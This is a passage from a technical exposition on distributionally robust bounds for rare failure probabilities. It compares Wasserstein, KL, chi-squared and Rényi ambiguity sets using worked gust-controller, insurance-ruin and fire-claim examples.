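The bound holds for every $u$. At the value of $u$ where the budget runs out, the terms in $d^k$ cancel $(\delta/u)^k$ and leave exactly $P_0(d \le u)$. The right side involves only the nominal model, so an analyst can estimate it without constructing the worst-case distribution.

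If the nominal model is a finite list of trajectories, the budget equation may have no exact solution, because the amount of budget used jumps as $u$ passes each one. The worst-case distribution then moves only part of the last trajectory's mass. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (2026) gives an elementary proof for order 1 when failure means exceeding a threshold. It treats the problem as a fractional knapsack, in which one fills a bag with the best-value items and cuts the last one to fit. Suppose that 1,000 simulated episodes contain no failure and that the four nearest ones are 1.5, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.5 away from failing. With $\delta = 0.007$, the budget is 7 in units of one episode's mass. Moving the first three episodes to failure uses 5.5, and the remaining 1.5 is enough to move 0.6 of the fourth, so $q = 3.6/1000$, whereas a KL ball around the same 1,000 episodes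 would give zero.

For a quick answer, one can avoid solving for the margin. Choose any $\eta > 0$ and consider a plan for turning $P_0$ into $Q$. If mass ends up in the failure set, it either started within $\eta$ of it or travelled more than $\eta$. For order 1, Markov's inequality limits the share that travels so far to $\delta/\eta$, so

$$Q(A) \le P_0\big(d(x,A)\le \eta\big) + \frac{\delta}{\eta} \qquad \text{for every } \eta > 0.$$

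In the gust example with $\delta = 0.1$, the best choice, $\eta \approx 2.3$, gives a bound of 0.051, while the exact worst case is 0.039. If the budget equation has a solution, the bound at the best $\eta$ is at most twice the exact worst case. This is because at $\eta = u$ the first term is $q$, and the second is at most $q$ since $\delta = \mathbb{E}[d\,\mathbf{1}\{d \le u\}] \le uq$.

All these formulas require the distance to failure, whereas an f-divergence bound requires only $p_0$. For a trained network, that distance has no known formula. A search for the smallest disturbance that causes a failure may not find it, so the search tends to overstate $d(x,A)$ and therefore understate $q$. Only a proven lower bound on the distance ensures that $q$ is not understated.

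The Wasserstein bound can reveal fragility that an f-divergence bound does not reflect. Suppose another controller still has $p_0 = 10^{-6}$, but its failures lie in tiny pockets spread so evenly that every trajectory is within 0.1 of one. Its worst-case failure probability over a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 is 1 for every order, while an f-divergence ball gives it the same bound as the original controller.

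### Three orders at the same radius

In the gust example, a radius of 0.1 is just large enough to allow a mean gust of 0.01. The distance $4.753 - X$ depends on a single normal variable, so the budget equation reduces to a one-dimensional integral. The last row of the table uses a failure threshold of 70.34 for the sum of the gusts instead of 47.53, which lowers $p_0$ to $10^{-12}$.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
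|---|---|---|---|
| Margin $u$ | 2.99 | 2.03 | 0.10 |
| Largest amount added to each gust | 0.299 | 0.203 | 0.010 |
| $q$ when $p_0 = 10^{-6}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-2}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $q$ when $p_0 = 10^{-12}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-2}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-12}$ |

At the same radius, the bound for order 1 is about 24,000 times the bound for order infinity, because order 1 lets a small amount of mass move far. In a ball of order $k$ and radius $\delta$, at most $(\delta/D)^k$ of the mass can move a distance $D$. An episode with $X = 1.75$, which is not unusual, is about 3 units from failure. With a radius of 0.1, up to 3.3% of the mass can move that far under order 1 and up to 0.11% under order 2. Under order infinity, no mass can move more than 0.1, so only episodes already within 0.1 of failure can fail.

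In one wind model on the edge of the order-1 ball, every gust has mean 0.01 and the failure probability is $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. This model is also a worst case for order infinity, so the order-infinity ball protects against small systematic errors and little else. In the stormy model, also on the edge of the order-1 ball, one episode in a thousand has 10 added to every gust, and the failure probability is $10^{-3}$. This is still far below the order-1 worst case of 0.039, because the storms move probability mass a distance of 100 when 3 would be enough.

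The worst-case distribution is odd in a different way from its f-divergence counterpart. Under order 1, it adds just enough to each gust to cause a failure in every episode with $X$ between 1.77 and 4.753, about one episode in 26. No single change is implausible, since none exceeds 0.3 standard deviations per gust. But the gusts would have to increase only in the episodes close enough to failure for such small changes to cause one, and almost all the failures would lie exactly on the boundary of the failure set.

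### An insurer's ruin

Blanchet and Murthy apply the result to an insurer that starts with some capital, collects premiums 10% above the expected claims and receives one claim per unit of time on average. The insurer is ruined if its capital reaches zero within 100 units of time. The probability of ruin is hard to compute, so actuaries often replace the stream of claims with Brownian motion, a continuous random path, matched to the mean and variance of the claims. Because this path has no jumps, it leaves out the possibility that a single claim wipes out the insurer's capital. Claims in the example are heavy-tailed, exceeding $x$ with probability $x^{-2.2}$.

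The ambiguity set is an order-2 Wasserstein ball around the Brownian model. Distances between paths are measured in the Skorokhod $J_1$ metric, which allows small shifts in timing. The distance from a surviving path to ruin is then the least capital the insurer had left at any time. Enlarging the failure set is therefore the same as reducing the initial capital, so the worst-case ruin probability equals the ruin probability under the Brownian model with less initial capital.

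*Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (Ichiba and Shi, 2026) repeats the example and adds the true ruin probability, estimated by simulating the claims directly.

| Initial capital | Reduced capital | Ruin probability, Brownian model | Ruin probability, simulated claims | Worst-case ruin probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 51 | $4.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.049 |
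| 150 | 63 | $4.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.018 |
| 200 | 69 | $5.1 \times 10^{-11}$ | $9.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.010 |
| 250 | 74 | $6.8 \times 10^{-16}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.0065 |

At a capital of 250, the Brownian model understates the ruin probability by a factor of about $10^{12}$, while the worst case overstates it by a factor of 12. No KL ball around the Brownian model could have helped, because the model gives probability zero to any path with a jump.

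Relying on the bound still means holding more capital than necessary. To keep the ruin probability below 1%, the Brownian model requires a capital of 60 and the robust bound about 200. According to the simulated claims, the true requirement lies between 50 and 100. The method also depends on a well-chosen radius. Blanchet and Murthy estimated theirs from samples of the true claims, by matching simulated claim streams to Brownian paths, so that the ball would contain the true process with high probability.

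### How fast the bound falls

The worst case in the ruin example stays at about ten times the true probability partly because the two happen to fall at similar rates. Between capitals of 150 and 250, the worst case falls almost exactly as the inverse square of the capital. The true probability falls nearly as slowly, because the claims are so heavy-tailed that a single large one is enough to ruin the insurer. If the claims had light tails, the true probability would fall exponentially, while the bound would still fall as an inverse square.

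The gust example shows where the power comes from. Let $r$ be the failure threshold for $X$, here 4.753. Half of all nominal episodes have $X > 0$, so they are less than $r$ away from failure. Taking a mass of $(\delta/r)^k$ from among them and moving it into the failure set costs less than $\delta^k$. Hence

$$q \ge \left(\frac{\delta}{r}\right)^{k}$$

whenever the right side is below one half. The tail of the nominal model plays no part in this argument. Meanwhile $p_0$ falls roughly as $e^{-r^2/2}$, faster than exponentially.

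Ahn and colleagues prove a more general result for order 2. If the nominal model is standard normal and a convex failure set recedes to a distance $r$ from the origin, then $r^2 q$ is asymptotically at least $\delta^2$. The budget equation implies $\delta^2 \le u^2 q$, since no trajectory moves further than $u$, and they show that $u/r$ tends to 1. This gives only a lower bound on the worst case. In the gust example, $\delta^2/r^2$ is $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$, about a seventh of the actual worst case.

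Their numerical example has a wedge-shaped failure set in two dimensions, for which they also designed an importance-sampling algorithm. With a radius of 0.001, the worst-case probability is $2.4 \times 10^{-3}$ at $r = 2$ and $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ at $r = 5$. Direct integration gives nominal probabilities of about $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$ and $8.5 \times 10^{-9}$. The same radius therefore gives a bound less than twice the nominal probability at $r = 2$, but about 360 times it at $r = 5$, where failure is much rarer.

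Heavy-tailed nominal models behave the same way. Birghila and colleagues consider a positive loss that exceeds $x$ with probability falling like $x^{-\beta}$. They use an order-1 ball and measure the distance between two losses as $|x^s - y^s|$, where $1 \le s < \beta$. The worst-case probability of exceeding $x$ then behaves like

$$\delta\, x^{-s} \quad \text{as } x \to \infty,$$

whatever the value of $\beta$. A mass of $\delta x^{-s}$ is simply what the budget can carry from ordinary losses out to $x$. With the ordinary distance, $s = 1$, doubling a large $x$ roughly halves the worst-case probability, whereas it divides the nominal probability by about $2^{\beta}$.

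No ball of finite order avoids this problem. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) points out that a ball of order $p$ always contains distributions whose tails fall like $x^{-(p+\varepsilon)}$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Mixing a small share of a power-law model into the nominal one produces such a distribution. The average $p$-th power of the distance moved is finite, so a small enough share keeps the mixture within any positive radius. As a result, decisions that meet the robust requirement become exponentially more expensive than those that meet the ordinary one when the nominal model has light tails, and polynomially more expensive when it has heavy tails.

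Taking the worst case can also greatly inflate measures of severity. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) studies the average loss in the worst fraction $\beta$ of cases. Over an order-1 ball of radius $\delta$, the worst-case distribution shifts that whole fraction upwards by a constant. The largest shift the radius allows is $\delta/\beta$, which is 100 when $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$. The tail still decays at its nominal rate, but a shift of 100 is enormous compared with the spread of a light tail.

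How much the bound overstates the true failure probability depends on the kind of error in the model. Ichiba and Shi tested this on simulated share prices over a year, with a failure event of nominal probability $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$. They limited the average change in four features of the price path, so their set resembles an order-1 ball, and they chose its size separately to cover each alternative model. In one alternative, a crisis affects one path in ten, and the bound is about four times the failure probability under that model. In another, the expected yearly return drops from 5% to −10% on every path, and the bound is almost 700 times too high. This is consistent with the gust example, where a few storms come much closer to the order-1 worst case than a small shift in every episode does.

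### Choosing the metric

Everything so far has used the Euclidean distance between trajectories, which adds up squared differences over time. This choice determines which errors count as small, and the result depends on the units. If a disturbance combines a position in metres with an angle in radians, the plain Euclidean distance treats an error of one metre as equal to an error of one radian. In Warner and colleagues' noise model for the truck, the smallest standard deviation is 1 along the road and 0.2 across it. An error of 1 across the road can thus be five standard deviations, yet it adds the same distance as an error of 1 along the road, which is at most one standard deviation. Measuring distance in the standardised noise instead puts both directions on the same scale. Ichiba and Shi do something similar by dividing each feature of a path by its typical spread under the nominal model.

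The Euclidean distance is one way to combine errors at different times. One could instead use the largest change to any single gust, or the sum of the absolute changes. The table gives the order-1 worst case for two controllers with $p_0 = 10^{-6}$. Each radius is just large enough to allow a mean gust of 0.01.

| | Largest change, $\delta = 0.01$ | Euclidean, $\delta = 0.1$ | Sum of changes, $\delta = 1$ |
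|---|---|---|---|
| Fails if the sum of the gusts exceeds 47.53 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Fails if any one gust exceeds 5.61 | 0.0065 | 0.049 | 0.38 |

The first controller's bound is the same in every column because a steady push is one of the smallest changes that make it fail under all three metrics. The second controller, which fails from a single large gust, looks six times safer than the first under the largest-change metric and ten times more dangerous under the sum. The choice of metric can therefore determine which of two agents appears more robust, even when every ball contains the same plausible error.

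The Euclidean ball gives the controller that fails on the alternating sum $x_1 - x_2 + \dots - x_{100}$ the same bound as the original controller, 0.039. To give the two different bounds, the metric has to reflect how wind behaves. Suppose that making the same change to every gust keeps its Euclidean length, and any other pattern of change counts as ten times as long. Then the original controller's bound stays at 0.039 and the other's falls to 0.0053.

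Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, propose two criteria for a metric on rare events. Outcomes that are close together should have similar probabilities, and rarer outcomes should lie further from the normal state. They warn against the discrete metric, which sets the distance between any two different outcomes to 1. Every trajectory that does not fail is then equally far from failure, and the order-1 ball becomes a total variation ball with $q = p_0 + \delta$. In their test problem, a small supply network whose nodes can fail, a design made robust in this metric performs no better at any radius than a non-robust one.

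An analyst can also choose the metric to suit the failure. The $J_1$ metric works well for ruin because, as Ichiba and Shi explain, the whole budget goes into closing the gap between a path's lowest point and zero. It has no such advantage for other events. Their metric is meant for many events and uses path signatures, a standard list of integrals that summarise the order and size of a path's movements. At a capital of 250, it gives a ruin bound of 0.034, or 0.023 if the path's running minimum and maximum are included, whereas the $J_1$ bound is 0.0065. An analyst who tests an agent for several kinds of failure has to weigh the looser bounds from a general metric against the work of justifying a separate metric and radius for each kind.

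### Disturbances outside the nominal support

Unlike a forward KL or chi-squared ball, a Wasserstein ball can include disturbances that the nominal model rules out, as long as they are close enough to possible ones. With a radius of 0.05, a ball of any order contains the model in which an instrument rounds each gust to the nearest 0.01. Subramanyam and colleagues add that a ball of any positive radius contains distributions that give positive probability to any given outcome, provided that distances are finite. They consider this a main reason to prefer Wasserstein balls when most possible failures have never occurred in the data. The property holds only for finite orders, because order infinity limits how far mass can move. In their network, a robust design based on few observations strongly outperformed one that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities.

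The same freedom also allows physically impossible disturbances, such as a car that jumps sideways between two time steps. Defining the space of trajectories to contain only possible ones excludes these disturbances. The duality result still applies if the restricted space is closed. The distance to failure cannot decrease when there are fewer allowed destinations, so the bound cannot get looser.

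However, a Wasserstein ball large enough to include a given model may be too large to give a useful bound. The constant-wind model, in which a single draw sets all 100 gusts, lies outside every KL ball but at an order-2 Wasserstein distance of about 13.4 from the independent model. A radius of 4.86 is enough to move every nominal episode into the failure set, so any order-2 ball that includes constant wind gives a worst-case failure probability of 1.

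## How loose the bounds become as failures get rarer

Two balls with the same radius can differ in how cautious they are. To compare them fairly, we choose one shifted model and give each ball the smallest radius that contains it. In our shifted model every gust has mean 0.01, so $X$ has mean 0.1 instead of 0. An analyst could easily miss an error of this size, because even the average of 10,000 recorded gusts has a standard error of 0.01. We measure the looseness of a bound as its ratio to the failure probability under the shifted model.

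### The same error in every ball

When the mean of a standard normal variable $X$ moves by $m$, the KL divergence is $m^2/2$, the chi-squared divergence is $e^{m^2}-1$, and the Wasserstein distance of every order is $m$. The table uses $m = 0.1$ and three controllers, which fail when $X$ exceeds 3.09, 4.75 and 6.00.

| | Radius | $p_0 = 10^{-3}$ | $p_0 = 10^{-6}$ | $p_0 = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
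| Failure probability under the shifted model | | $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Bound: Wasserstein, order infinity | 0.1 | $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Bound: chi-squared | 0.01005 | $4.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Bound: KL | 0.005 | $5.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | $8.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
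| Bound: Wasserstein, order 2 | 0.1 | $1.9 \times 10^{-2}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Bound: Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.1 | $8.1 \times 10^{-2}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-2}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-2}$ |
| Bound: total variation | 0.0399 | $4.1 \times 10^{-2}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{-2}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{-2}$ |

For a failure with $p_0 = 10^{-3}$, the chi-squared and KL bounds are about three and four times the failure probability under the shifted model, which is tight enough for many purposes. These factors grow to 62 and 530 at $10^{-6}$, and to about 1,700 and 230,000 at $10^{-9}$. The total variation and order-1 Wasserstein bounds are 29 and 58 times the failure probability at $10^{-3}$, and about 24,000 times at $10^{-6}$.

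In the KL row, making a controller a million times safer under the nominal model, which reduces $p_0$ by a factor of a million, lowers the bound by a factor of only 13. The chi-squared bound falls faster, by a factor of 30 to 40 each time $p_0$ falls by a factor of 1,000.

The order-infinity ball looks perfect in the comparison only because the error there, an equal push on every gust, is also the worst case the ball contains. The ranking reverses when the error is the stormy model, in which one episode in a thousand has violent gusts. If each ball has just the radius it needs to contain that model, the total variation bound of $10^{-3}$ is exact and the order-1 Wasserstein bound is 39 times too high. The KL bound is 0.41, the order-2 Wasserstein bound is about 0.56, and the chi-squared and order-infinity bounds are both 1. Looseness therefore depends on both the ball and the error, so an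 analyst who expects rare storms should not choose a ball by how it performs on small shifts.

### Where the budget goes

The KL bound stays high because the worst-case distribution has the same divergence as the shifted model but concentrates it on failures. The shifted model changes the probability of every trajectory a little. When the divergence is computed with $f(t) = t\log t - t + 1$, which is never negative, the failure set contributes only about one part in 30,000 of the shifted model's total. It contributes 99.99% of the total for the worst-case distribution, which changes only the proportion of failures.

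Rarity does little to prevent this, because the KL divergence needed to move probability into the failure set rises only logarithmically as failures get rarer. The move takes an average of 5.8 units of divergence per unit of probability at $p_0 = 10^{-6}$ and 11.9 at $p_0 = 10^{-9}$, so the same radius still allows about half as much probability to move. Under the shifted model, however, the failure probability falls almost in proportion to $p_0$, so the bound becomes looser nearly as fast as the failure gets rarer.

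For the f-divergence balls, the bound stays close to $p_0$ when the radius is no larger than $p_0$. At $\delta = p_0$, total variation and chi-squared both give about $2p_0$, and KL gives about $2.7p_0$. But for a one-in-a-million failure, a KL radius of $10^{-6}$ allows a mean gust of at most 0.00014, and few analysts know the mean wind that precisely. A radius large enough to cover realistic errors is thousands of times larger than the failure probability.

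The same ratio appears in learning theory. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, ask how many labelled examples a learner needs before its classifier's worst-case error is below $\varepsilon$. They take the worst case over a ball of a power divergence, whose order they call $k$. If some available classifier makes no errors, the number of examples needed without robustness grows like $1/\varepsilon$. With a fixed positive radius, it grows like $1/\varepsilon^{k/(k-1)}$, which is $1/\varepsilon^2$ for chi-squared. The exponent increases without limit as $k$ approaches 1, the KL case. The ordinary rate returns when the radius is small compared with $\varepsilon$, so for a given radius, robustness requires proportionally more extra examples as the target error gets smaller.

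### Working back from a required level

The perturbed risk level is the highest $p_0$ that keeps the worst case below a required level. A looser bound lowers this level and so requires a sturdier controller. For a worst-case failure probability of at most $10^{-4}$ and the radii from the comparison above, the last column of the table gives the threshold that $X$ must exceed before the controller fails, with a higher threshold meaning a sturdier controller.

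| | Highest $p_0$ allowed | Failure threshold for $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted model alone | $6.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 3.8 |
| Chi-squared | $9.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 4.8 |
| KL | $7 \times 10^{-27}$ | 10.7 |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | $1 \times 10^{-44}$ | 14.0 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | about $10^{-219{,}000}$ | 1,004 |
| Total variation | none | none |

Under order 1, the controller would have to withstand an average gust of 100 standard deviations for a whole episode. No controller can satisfy the total variation requirement, because the radius alone exceeds $10^{-4}$. (The Wasserstein rows hold only for the gust example, since that bound depends on the shape of the failure set and not just on $p_0$.)

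Even the chi-squared requirement takes a lot of testing to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that $p_0$ is below some level, the number of failure-free episodes needed is about three divided by that level. That is 30,000 episodes for a plain limit of $10^{-4}$ and 3.1 million for the chi-squared level. At the pace of Warner and colleagues' truck simulations, the first test would take 16 days and the second about four and a half years. The KL level would take about $4 \times 10^{26}$ episodes.

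Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, made a comparison of this kind for 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each of five discrepancies, they searched for the normal nominal model whose ball needed the smallest radius to contain all 25. They then computed how low the nominal risk must be to keep the true risk below 0.01.

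A direct limit on the likelihood ratio allowed the largest nominal risk. It requires $Q(A) \le M\,P_0(A)$ for every event $A$, so the allowed nominal risk is the required level divided by $M$, which was 0.0049 for $M = 2.05$. The allowed risk was 0.0003 for chi-squared and 0 for KL, Hellinger and total variation. Heinlein and colleagues conclude that those last three discrepancies allow no violations.

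The zeros for Hellinger and total variation mean that no nominal risk is low enough, because these bounds have a positive floor, which here lies above 0.01. The KL zero looks like rounding, because with their radius of 0.19 the equation for the forward KL ball gives about $2 \times 10^{-11}$, which is positive but too small to be of practical use.

The allowed risks are also measured under different nominal models, which exaggerates some of the gaps between them. A limit on the likelihood ratio is possible only if the nominal model's tail is at least as heavy as that of every distribution the limit must cover, so the nominal model fitted for this limit had a standard deviation of 2.03, compared with 1.75 for chi-squared and 1.59 for KL. For the same reason, no finite $M$ covers the 0.1 shift in the gust example, where the likelihood ratio $e^{0.1X - 0.005}$ has no upper limit. A wider nominal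 model makes any given extreme event more probable, so a limit of 0.0049 on that probability is harder to meet.

The limits can be compared on one scale by converting them into thresholds. Suppose a system fails when the disturbance exceeds a threshold. To meet the requirement, the threshold must be at least 5.4 under the likelihood-ratio limit, 6.1 under chi-squared and 10.5 under KL. The chi-squared threshold is therefore only 13% higher than the likelihood-ratio threshold, although the chi-squared limit seemed sixteen times as strict. The KL threshold is still nearly twice the likelihood-ratio threshold.

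### Growth of the gap in published examples

In the wedge example from Ahn and colleagues, the gap between the worst-case and nominal failure probabilities widens as failures get rarer, even with a radius of only 0.001. The failure set is $x_1 \ge r + 5\lvert x_2 \rvert$. The worst-case probabilities are from their paper, and the nominal ones come from direct integration.

| $r$ | Nominal probability | Worst case, order 2 | Ratio |
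|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1.8 |
| 3 | $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 3.9 |
| 4 | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 20 |
| 5 | $8.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 360 |

The ball allows the whole distribution to move by 0.001 towards the wedge, which would raise the failure probability at $r = 5$ by about half a percent. Almost all of the factor of 360 comes from models that concentrate the movement on the few points where it causes a failure.

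The bounds are less loose for the Danish fire insurance claims that Birghila and colleagues analysed. They fitted a heavy-tailed generalized Pareto distribution to the largest 5% of the claims, those above 9.97 million kroner. They then built two balls around the fitted model, a power-divergence ball of order 2.86 and radius 0.01, and an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 3.2 that measures distance between claims raised to the power 1.5. They report that both worst-case curves lie only slightly above the model's 95% confidence limits.

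Solving their equations for two claim sizes shows that the ratio grows here too. Under the fitted model, a claim exceeds 100 million kroner with probability $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$, or about once in six years at the recorded rate of claims. The worst case is $2.8 \times 10^{-3}$ for the power divergence, 3 times the nominal value, and $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$ for the Wasserstein ball, 7 times the nominal value. A claim exceeds 1,000 million kroner with nominal probability $8.9 \times 10^{-6}$, or about once in 570 years, and the worst case is 15 times as high for the power divergence and 16 times as high for the Wasserstein ball.

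These factors are far smaller than those in the gust example at similar values of $p_0$. The fitted tail is already heavy, so the ball allows a smaller relative increase in tail probability. Confidence limits are also a lenient standard for comparison, because they are wide when there are few large claims.

Birghila and colleagues take the closeness of the curves as a sign that the fitted model has no large error. That inference is weak for the Wasserstein curve as well as the power-divergence one. They set the Wasserstein radius to the distance between the fitted model and the recorded claims, which they had also used to fit the model. A model that is wrong only about claims larger than any on record would produce much the same radius as a correct one.

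### Are the bounds too loose to use?

Each bound is mathematically tight: it is the exact supremum of the failure probability over its set of distributions, so any lower number would be wrong for some distribution in that set. An analyst can call the bound loose only because the set includes distributions the analyst finds implausible.

The gust example shows how much those distributions contribute. If the KL radius stays at 0.005 but the gusts must be jointly normal, with any means, variances and correlations, the highest failure probability is about $4.9 \times 10^{-6}$, mostly because a slight correlation between gusts raises the variance of $X$ by 14%. Without the restriction, the bound is nearly 180 times higher. An analyst can use the lower bound only with good reason to believe the gusts are jointly normal. Assuming normality for convenience is not enough, because the lower bound leaves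 out the case in which that assumption is wrong, which the unrestricted bound covers.

*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* argues in general terms that distributionally robust bounds are too cautious, and attributes this to heavy tails. A KL ball of any positive radius around a power-law model with a finite mean contains models whose mean is infinite. A chi-squared ball around a power-law model contains models whose tail exponent is barely more than half the nominal one. Neither ball takes account of any evidence the analyst has about how fast the tail falls.

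A bound that looks hopelessly loose as a probability can still give a reasonable design margin. For a normal model and a chi-squared ball, the same paper proves that the worst-case average loss in the worst fraction $\beta$ of cases tends to $\sqrt{2}$ times its nominal value as $\beta$ shrinks, whatever the radius. In the gust example, a nominal failure probability of $10^{-4}$ corresponds to a threshold of 3.7, and the chi-squared requirement raises it to 4.8. An engineer may well accept having to build a controller that withstands a push 28% stronger. The KL requirement of 10.7 is harder to defend, and the order-1 Wasserstein requirement is far too large to be practical.

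Tighter sets can have the opposite problem and understate the model risk. *What's in a ball?* (2015) considers the expected value of a Weibull variable, given that it exceeds its 95% quantile. The worst case over a KL ball around the nominal model is infinite, while the worst case over an α-divergence ball, which restricts the tails more, is finite. The paper calibrates the α-divergence balls so that their worst case is 10% above the nominal value, and compares them with a new divergence at the same radius. It concludes that the α-divergence figure can be substantially too low.

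Numerical tests in the paper on tail risk functionals show the same danger when the nominal model has the wrong tail. The tests bounded the average of the worst 1% of losses for one heavy-tailed and one light-tailed loss distribution. When the nominal model was a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance, the worst case over a chi-squared ball around it was only 0.3 times the true value for the heavy-tailed distribution and 0.7 times for the light-tailed one. When the nominal model had the right tail, the worst case was 1.9 and 1.4 times the true value, respectively. A chi-squared bound can therefore be too low when the nominal tail is wrong, even if it is far too high for a small shift in the mean.

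Sometimes the true model is nearly as bad as the set allows. In a control test, Heinlein and colleagues drew nominal disturbances uniformly from a square, but let the real disturbances fall only in its four corners, where their density was four times the nominal one. The controller planned with 1,000 nominal samples, and large disturbances were the most likely to violate its constraints. The bound from the likelihood-ratio limit was only slightly higher than the simulated violation rate. The real distribution had its extra probability where the failures were, as every worst case in this section assumes.

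## Ambiguity sets that give tighter bounds

An ambiguity set can give a tighter bound than a KL set only if it excludes models in which every failing episode is hundreds of times as likely as in the nominal model. To justify excluding them, an analyst must know some property of the disturbances, such as how heavy their tails can be, that a KL radius cannot express.

### Rényi balls

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ is

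$$R_\alpha(Q \,\|\, P_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)} \log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L^\alpha].$$

Atar and colleagues use this normalisation. Many other sources divide by $\alpha - 1$ alone, which makes the divergence $\alpha$ times as large. As $\alpha$ falls to 1, the divergence tends to the KL divergence if it is finite for some order above 1. A higher order gives more weight to trajectories with a large likelihood ratio.

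Atar and colleagues obtain their bound on rare events from a more general variational formula, but for a single event Hölder's inequality is enough. It limits the average of a product:

$$Q(A) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L\,\mathbf{1}_A] \le \left(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L^\alpha]\right)^{1/\alpha} p_0^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log Q(A) \le \frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\log p_0 + (\alpha-1)\,R_\alpha(Q \,\|\, P_0).$$

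For a single order, a Rényi ball is a power-divergence ball with its radius on a different scale, because $R_\alpha$ is an increasing function of the power divergence of the same order. The two-number equation therefore still gives the exact worst case, and two controllers with the same $p_0$ still get the same bound. The improvement comes from using high orders.

In the shifted model, where every gust has mean 0.01 and $X$ has mean 0.1, $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L^\alpha] = e^{0.005\,\alpha(\alpha-1)}$. The divergence is thus 0.005 at every order. With that radius and $p_0 = 10^{-6}$, the bounds are:

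| Order $\alpha$ | Hölder bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (chi-squared) | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 5 | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 10 | $4.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 53 | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 200 | $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |

Hölder's inequality gives a bound that is up to ten times looser than necessary at low orders, because it omits the contribution of successful episodes to $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L^\alpha]$. This contribution is negligible at high orders.

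If the divergence is at most $r$ at every order, the best order is $\alpha = \sqrt{\log(1/p_0)/r}$, and the bound becomes

$$Q(A) \le \exp\!\left(-\Big(\sqrt{\log(1/p_0)} - \sqrt{r}\Big)^2\right)$$

as long as $r < \log(1/p_0)$. In the example the best order is 52.6 and the bound is $1.68 \times 10^{-6}$, while the failure probability under the shifted model is $1.63 \times 10^{-6}$. The bound is also about 3% too high at $p_0 = 10^{-3}$ and at $p_0 = 10^{-9}$, so its looseness, unlike that of the KL bound, does not grow as failures get rarer.

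Longer episodes show why KL does so much worse. Suppose an episode has $n$ gusts and the controller fails when their average exceeds 0.4753. Then $p_0$ falls roughly like $e^{-0.113n}$. The radius needed to allow a mean gust of 0.01 is $0.00005n$, because the divergence adds up over independent gusts. Under KL, the worst case is roughly the radius divided by $\log(1/p_0)$. Both grow in proportion to $n$, so the bound levels off at $0.00005/0.113 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{-4}$. The Rényi bound adds the radius to $\log p_0$, after multiplication by $\alpha - 1$. Both terms are again proportional to $n$, so the bound still falls exponentially, like $e^{-0.108n}$, the same rate as for the shifted model itself.

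### What a high order assumes

Episodes with $X$ near 5.3 dominate the average $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L^{53}]$ for the shifted model, and these episodes are failures because they exceed the threshold of 4.753. Whether the divergence of order 53 is small therefore depends on the likelihood ratio among failures, so it cannot be confirmed from a record with no pushes near 5.3.

Very small errors can break the assumption. For a normal $X$ with variance $v > 1$, the divergence from the nominal model is finite only for orders below $v/(v-1)$. If each pair of gusts has a correlation of 0.0002, then $v = 1.02$ and the divergence of order 53 is infinite, although the failure probability rises only to $1.26 \times 10^{-6}$. If the correlation is 0.01, the divergence is infinite for every order above 2.01. An order-2 ball just large enough to contain that model gives a bound of $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$, about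 6.5 times the model's failure probability. If the gusts have a power-law tail, their Rényi divergence from the nominal model is infinite for every order above 1, even where their KL divergence is finite.

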